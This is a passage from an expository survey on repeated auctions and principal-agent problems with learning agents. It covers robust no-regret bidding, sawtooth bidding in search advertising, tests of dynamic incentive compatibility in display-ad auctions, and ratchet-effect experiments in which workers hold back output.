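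*Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) bounds how much a principal can gain or lose when the agent is learning. Against an agent with swap regret $r$ per round, she gets at most order $r$ more than her Stackelberg value, but in some problems she can get order $\sqrt r$ less. The agent's random mistakes can therefore lower her payoff far more than his own. The upper bound applies to contracts, but it can fail when the agent has private information, as a buyer does. For the bound to hold then, the agent's learning must have a stronger property, such as low regret compared with behaving as he does at other values.

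### Making ordinary bidding algorithms safe

Low swap regret protects a learner in every game, including games built to exploit his weakness. A seller has less freedom in an auction, and two papers from 2026 show that almost any standard algorithm can protect a bidder if he gives it the right data. They build on work by Kumar, Schneider and Sivan, who proved this for online gradient ascent.

The bidder no longer runs a separate copy for each value. In each round he chooses what fraction of his values will lead to each bid, with higher values getting higher bids. Take a single price $p$, let him buy at the highest fraction $q$ of his values, and let $v(q)$ be the lowest value at which he buys. If he raises $q$ slightly, his expected surplus changes at the rate $v(q)-p$. The seller earns $pq$, which equals

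$$q\,v(q)\;-\;q\,\bigl(v(q)-p\bigr).$$

The part $q\,v(q)$ is what a fixed price of $v(q)$ would earn from a truthful buyer, so it cannot exceed the revenue of the best fixed price. The rest, $-q(v(q)-p)$, is what the buyer would gain by cutting his purchases to zero if his surplus kept changing at the current rate. For an algorithm that learns from these rates, the gains sum to at most its regret. The seller's total revenue is therefore at most that of the best fixed price plus the algorithm's regret.

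When values are uniform between 0 and 1, the free-then-expensive schedule earns the seller 0.347 per round from a buyer who runs a separate copy of the learning algorithm for each value, compared with 0.25 from the best fixed price. It earns almost nothing from a buyer who learns from the rates. During the free half, he soon buys at nearly every value, so the rate, which is the value at his cutoff, falls close to zero. He therefore builds up little credit for buying and stops soon after the price rises to 1.

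Cai, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Online Linear Optimization Sufficient for Strategic Robustness?*, prove the result for one buyer in first-price auctions. With $K$ possible bids, Hedge has regret of order $\sqrt{T\log K}$, and the seller's gain is at most of that order. Ignoring constants, this is about 2,100 for 100 bids and a million rounds, compared with 10,000 for gradient ascent. A modified algorithm limits the seller's gain to a constant, however long the game lasts. Cai and colleagues also construct a buyer who has negative ordinary regret but still loses an amount of order $T$ to the seller, so the choice of data matters.

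Zhao (2026), in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, independently extends the method to several bidders and lets the seller change the auction every round, provided that a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning and a bidder who bids zero pays nothing. If all bidders use the method, the seller earns at most the revenue of Myerson's auction plus the sum of the bidders' regrets.

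Both methods require the bidder to see what every possible bid would have brought, which Braverman and colleagues' algorithm does not. Zhao's bidders must also know the distribution of their own values. Cai and colleagues let the buyer estimate this distribution from the values he has seen, shifted slightly down so that the estimate does not raise the cap on the seller's revenue.

### Agents that explore while they learn

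A principal may want only to guide a learning agent at the lowest cost. *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (Liu and Ratliff, 2024) studies a principal, such as a shopping website, that offers a bonus for each of $K$ options. The agent adds each bonus to his estimate of that option's value to him and picks the option with the highest sum. The principal sees his choice but not his estimates.

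This agent cannot be drawn into unpaid work, because he sees the current bonus and does not average it with past ones. But his estimates change as he tries the options, and so does the bonus needed to steer him. If he rates option A at 0.6 and, after nine trials, option B at 0.5, a bonus of just over 0.1 makes him choose B. If the tenth trial of B is worth nothing to him, his estimate drops to 0.45 and the necessary bonus rises to just over 0.15. Liu and Ratliff's algorithm therefore has him keep trying poor options occasionally, so that his estimates settle and later searches for the right bonus add little regret. Regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithmic factors, against a principal who always knows the smallest bonus that works.

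Agents may also try options at random. Liu and Ratliff assume that the probability of a random choice in round $t$ is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log(2t)/t}$, which allows about 7,000 random choices in a million rounds if the constant is 1. A single random choice could mislead the principal about the necessary bonus, so she repeats each search several times and uses the median result. Regret rises to order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. For an agent who explores but otherwise knows what each option is worth to him, Liu and Ratliff reduce an earlier regret bound of order $T^{11/12}$ to order $\sqrt{KT}$. With few options and a million rounds, these orders are about 316,000 and 1,000.

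### Planning buyers and learning buyers compared

A player who plans ahead can exploit one who follows a standard learning algorithm. A buyer who pretended to have a low value took most of a no-regret seller's revenue, and a planning seller can take almost everything from a mean-based buyer. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) describes the same pattern in auctions, contracts and games with private information, where the planner's gain over any fixed strategy is often of order $T$.

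A patient buyer who plans ahead can also give up nearly his whole surplus, as in the advance-payment schemes, because he expects good terms later, whereas the mean-based buyer pays because of good terms in the past. The mean-based buyer needs to know only what his bids have earned, and the seller needs no commitment because she will want to charge a high price when the time comes.

She does need to know that he is mean-based and roughly when the game will end. In general games, a good plan is also hard to compute. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always find a plan, even a randomised one, whose payoff per round is within a certain constant of the best possible against a known mean-based learner. Auctions and linear contracts avoid this difficulty because good plans for them have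 a simple form.

A seller loses money if she mistakes a planning buyer for a learner. In Braverman and colleagues' first example, a planning buyer would take the free items and then pay 1 only when the item is worth 1 to him, so the seller would earn at most 1/8 per round instead of 1/3. The best fixed price earns 1/4 per round from either buyer, so if she cannot tell them apart, the free-item schedule earns more only when over 60 per cent of her buyers are mean-based learners.

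## Evidence on whether buyers and workers hold back

A seller cannot tell from a single refusal whether the buyer is planning ahead or just has a low value for the good. Research on advertisers has therefore looked for bids that stable values cannot explain, and for auction rules that reward low bids. Experimenters can go further with workers, because they can measure how much people produce when they have no reason to hold back.

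### Sawtooth bidding in search advertising

Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, examined every bid from June 2002 to June 2003 in 1,000 top keyword markets on Overture, a search-advertising company. Overture ranked advertisers by their bids and generally charged each one its own bid per click.

In Edelman and Ostrovsky's example, a click is worth $0.60 to one advertiser and $0.80 to another. If the first bids $0.60, the second takes the top place with $0.61. The first can no longer win the top place profitably, so he drops to the minimum bid, say $0.05, and keeps second place for much less. The second then drops to $0.06, and the two outbid each other a cent at a time until they are back at $0.61. On a chart, the bids look like the teeth of a saw. Edelman and Ostrovsky found this pattern for most keywords and most of the year. Software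 made it worse, including Overture's own automatic bidding tool.

If the bids spend equal time at each step and there is only one advertising slot, the search engine earns about $0.33 per click, compared with $0.60 in a second-price auction with truthful bids. The estimated loss in the real markets was much smaller. Edelman and Ostrovsky took each advertiser's highest bid in a week as his value for that week and calculated what a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction would have earned. A VCG auction charges each advertiser for the value his presence takes from the others, which makes truthful bidding the best strategy in a single round. For keywords averaging at least ten bidders, VCG would have earned 7 to 9 per cent more than Overture did. Across all keywords it would have earned about a third less, because an advertiser with few rivals takes little value from others and so pays little.

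They regard these figures as too low, because an advertiser's highest bid may still be below his value. But one step in the calculation may make them too high. To compute Overture's actual revenue, they charged each advertiser one cent more than the next bid instead of his own bid. If advertisers paid their own bids, Overture earned more than this whenever the bids were more than a cent apart, and the gain from VCG would be smaller.

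By 2005, Google and Yahoo had moved to versions of the second-price auction. Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the top advertisement for ten keywords on both sites about every seven minutes for 12 days. The median time before it changed was 14 minutes on each site, too short to be explained by changes in the value of a click. Some markets were stable, and one advertiser held the top place for "car rent" on Yahoo throughout. In another market, an advertiser lost the top place on Google seven times in two days and had regained it by the next check each time, which suggests it used a fast bidding program. Edelman and Ostrovsky did not have the bids, so they could not confirm that these changes came from the same cycles.

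Gabbard, Kulesza and colleagues (2007), in *Empirical Price Modeling for Sponsored Search*, found a different tactic in search auctions called "jamming", which means bidding just below a rival to raise what the rival pays. Simple models with independent bids matched the average prices but predicted much less jamming than the data showed.

Both studies show that advertisers respond to one another and often do not bid their values, but neither shows anyone giving up surplus to mislead a seller. Overture's rules did not change in response to past bids, and the advertiser who dropped from $0.60 to $0.05 saved money on the next click, as a myopic bidder would. Two patient advertisers could have kept the bids near the minimum and taken turns at the top. Instead the bids climbed, which fits software that reacts to the latest bid better than it fits long-range planning.

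### Testing whether today's bid changes later reserves

An advertiser gains by holding back only if past bids affect the exchange's later prices, and he often cannot tell whether they do. *Testing Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (2018) shows how he can find out by changing his own bids and watching what he pays.

An advertiser who raises his bids to test whether the seller responds with a higher reserve price can be misled. Suppose he bids $3 in 40 per cent of auctions and $1 in the rest, and the seller sets the reserve that would have earned the most on these bids. A reserve of $3 earns $1.20 per auction and a reserve of $1 earns $1, so she chooses $3. If he adds $0.50 to every bid, a reserve of $3.50 earns $1.40 and one of $1.50 earns $1.50, so she lowers the reserve to $1.50. He might conclude that bidding high is safe. Multiplying every bid by the same factor avoids the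 problem, because the best reserve then rises by that factor.

The buyer must also vary his bids between the groups of auctions for which the seller sets separate reserves. If she sets one reserve per website and he raises a random half of his bids on each site, both halves face the same reserve, so comparing them can't show how his bids affect it.

In *Statistical Tests of Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions*, Munoz Medina, Lahaie and colleagues conclude from real auction data that a buyer can detect this kind of reserve-setting at reasonable cost. The test loses power if the seller's other business rules also constrain the reserve.

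These tests look for one particular policy. *Testing Dynamic Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (2019) instead starts from a theorem about all policies. Truthful bidding is optimal for every possible discount factor exactly when two conditions hold:

1. Each auction is truthful on its own.
2. The surplus a truthful bidder can expect later does not depend on his earlier bids.

To test the first condition, the advertiser multiplies each bid at random by $1-\alpha$, 1 or $1+\alpha$. Let $\hat u(b)$ be the surplus he would have if his bid $b$ were his true value, and let $x(v)$ be his chance of winning with a bid of $v$. In a truthful auction,

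$$\frac{\hat u(v)-\hat u((1-\alpha)v)}{\alpha}\;\le\; v\,x(v)\;\le\;\frac{\hat u((1+\alpha)v)-\hat u(v)}{\alpha}.$$

In a first-price auction $\hat u$ is always zero, so the right-hand inequality fails whenever the bidder wins anything. To test the second condition, the bidder scales all his bids in each group of auctions by a random factor for one day, then bids truthfully and checks whether his later surplus is related to that factor. His later surplus is lower in the groups where he bid more if the seller uses high bids to raise reserve prices, and higher in those groups if the seller stops inviting low bidders.

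Deng's *Dynamic Mechanism Design in Complex Environments* (2020) tests whether an advertiser can detect that its bids affect later auctions. It uses more than 20 million auction records from Google's ad exchange, covering one large advertiser over seven days. The bids were real, but Deng simulated the auctions and chose their rules. When the seller used a day's bids to set later reserve prices, scaling those bids by up to 20 per cent was enough to detect it, and cost the advertiser about 3 per cent of that day's surplus. When the seller instead charged a fee based on the advertiser's total surplus over several days, detecting an effect four days later took changes of up to 40 per cent, because the effect of each bid was spread over several days.

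*A Data-Driven Metric of Incentive Compatibility* (2020) measures how strong the temptation to bid low is. The metric is 1 for a truthful auction and 0 for a first-price auction. In the paper's simulations, setting the revenue-maximising reserve from past bids lowered the metric from 1 to 0.8. Charging winners their own bids in one auction out of five would lower it by the same amount. Here, a score of 0.8 means that an advertiser who lowers today's bids by 1 per cent gains later surplus worth about 0.2 per cent of the value of what he wins today. *Online Learning for Measuring Incentive Compatibility in Ad Auctions* (2019) develops a faster way to estimate how much a bidder can gain by misreporting when he cannot see how the auction works.

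These results describe the incentives the auctions create, and the simulations hold advertisers' bids fixed. They don't show whether real advertisers respond to those incentives, which has become harder to study since Google and much of the display industry switched to first-price auctions. Every sensible bidder in a first-price auction bids below his value, and an outsider cannot easily tell how much of that reduction is meant to lower the current price and how much is meant to lower future reserve prices.

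### Workers who stop at 29 envelopes

Factory workers have long described holding back to protect their pay. In 1931, Mathewson recorded the case of a man fitting brass plates whose fellow workers warned him that everyone's rate would be cut if the boss noticed his speed.

Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, paid students and others at Texas Tech University to stuff fundraising letters into envelopes. Each person worked for two ten-minute periods and earned 20 cents per envelope in the first. In three of the four main conditions, producing too much in the first period cut the rate to 10 cents in the second, a rule the experimenters announced beforehand.

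| Condition | Workers | What cut the second-period rate | Average output, first period | Share producing 29 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42 | Nothing | 34.6 | 24% |
| Individual | 45 | Own output above 29 | 29.4 | 71% |
| Group | 42 | Output above 29 from at least four of seven workers | 33.5 | 29% |
| Group, after three minutes' discussion | 49 | Same as group | 31.7 | 53% |

Under the individual rule, output fell by 15 per cent, and 36 per cent of workers finished exactly 28 or 29 envelopes, compared with 2 per cent in the baseline. A worker with average baseline output who stopped at 29 gave up about $1.12 in the first period and earned about $4.47 more in the second. Still, 29 per cent of workers finished more than 29 envelopes, compared with 76 per cent in the baseline. So roughly five in eight of those who could have passed 29 held back, and the rest lost money by continuing.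 If buyers were similar, the share who plan ahead would be well above 37 per cent, the level at which adjusting prices stops being better than a committed price in Patel and colleagues' two-round example.

Workers hardly held back under the group rule, since each could leave it to others. They held back again when the group could talk first. The resulting drop in average output was only weakly significant, but 37 per cent of workers stopped at 28 or 29. Bidders whose reserves depend only on their rivals' bids could collude in the same way.

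Cardella and Depew also found that workers who held back produced less in the second period, probably because they had practised less. A buyer who refuses an item does not lose skill, so results on workers may not carry over exactly to pricing.

Because the rule was announced, this experiment resembles the case of a seller who commits to a pricing algorithm. In most models of the ratchet effect, the worker has to guess how the employer will respond, and people seem to find that harder than responding to an announced rule. Cardella and Depew recount that in Chaudhuri's 1998 experiment, most workers revealed their productivity in the first period and the participants playing employers seldom raised the quota afterwards, so the workers had little reason to hold back.

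In *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999) had Chinese students and managers play a game between firms and planners. The managers had dealt with such planning in their jobs. More productive firms learned to imitate less productive ones, but slowly and never completely. Raising the stakes fivefold significantly increased strategic play at the start. Describing the game in terms of planners and managers made the managers play more strategically but hardly affected the students. Experience therefore mattered most when people recognised the situation, which suggests that a professional media buyer may hold back more readily than a student in a laboratory.

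Competition discourages holding back. A worker with other offers, for instance, has less to fear from revealing his ability. In a 2011 experiment by Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, a firm could charge a worker a higher fee after seeing high output. Cardella and Depew report that a substantial number of able workers chose low output to avoid the higher fee, but that this effect almost vanished when either firms or workers had to compete.

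Evidence from real workplaces is mixed. Cardella and Depew describe a field experiment by Bellemare and Shearer at a tree-planting firm, where workers planted less during a trial period when low output could bring a higher piece rate later. They also cite research by Macartney on bonus schemes for teachers, in which student results fell as expected if teachers were holding back to keep later targets low. Allen and Lueck found little sign of holding back in farm tenancy contracts, though Cardella and Depew doubt that Allen and Lueck's data could have revealed it.

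### How patient buyers are

These experiments provide little evidence about patience, since the envelope stuffers waited only about ten minutes between periods. Yet most guarantees for a learning seller depend on how much less the buyer cares about later rounds than the seller does. Amin and colleagues' argument that advertising opportunities expire quickly is less convincing for a shop that will have new visitors next month and will still want to reach them cheaply.

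The plausible range is wide. The example is again an advertiser who enters 1,000 auctions a day for a year, here with a value of up to 1 for each item. The table shows his effective horizon for several reasons to discount, and the smallest worst-case loss that the $T_\gamma/e$ bound allows the seller.

| Why later rounds count for less | Effective horizon, in auctions | Minimum worst-case loss per auction |
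|---|---|---|
| Weight falls by 10 per cent a year, like a cost of capital | 346,000 | 0.35 |
| 1 per cent chance each day that he leaves for good | 97,000 | 0.10 |
| Weight halves every month | 43,000 | 0.04 |
| Weight halves every day | 1,400 | 0.001 |

If the advertiser discounts the future only because of a normal cost of capital, he is almost as hard to learn from as one who does not discount at all. The seller probably has a similar cost of capital. By Vanunts and Drutsa's result for equal discounting, the seller then gains from learning from the advertiser's answers only if the advertiser has another reason to care less about the future, such as a short campaign or a manager judged on this quarter's results.

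*Testing Dynamic Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* questions the assumption that sellers know how buyers discount the future. An exchange deals with thousands of advertisers, mostly through agencies and bidding platforms, and Deng points out that these intermediaries do not know their clients' discount factors either.

An exchange could run an experiment to estimate how patient advertisers are, announcing that bids on some websites will affect reserve prices after a day and bids on others only after a month. Advertisers who care mainly about the near future would then shade their bids more on the first group of sites, while patient ones would shade almost equally on both.
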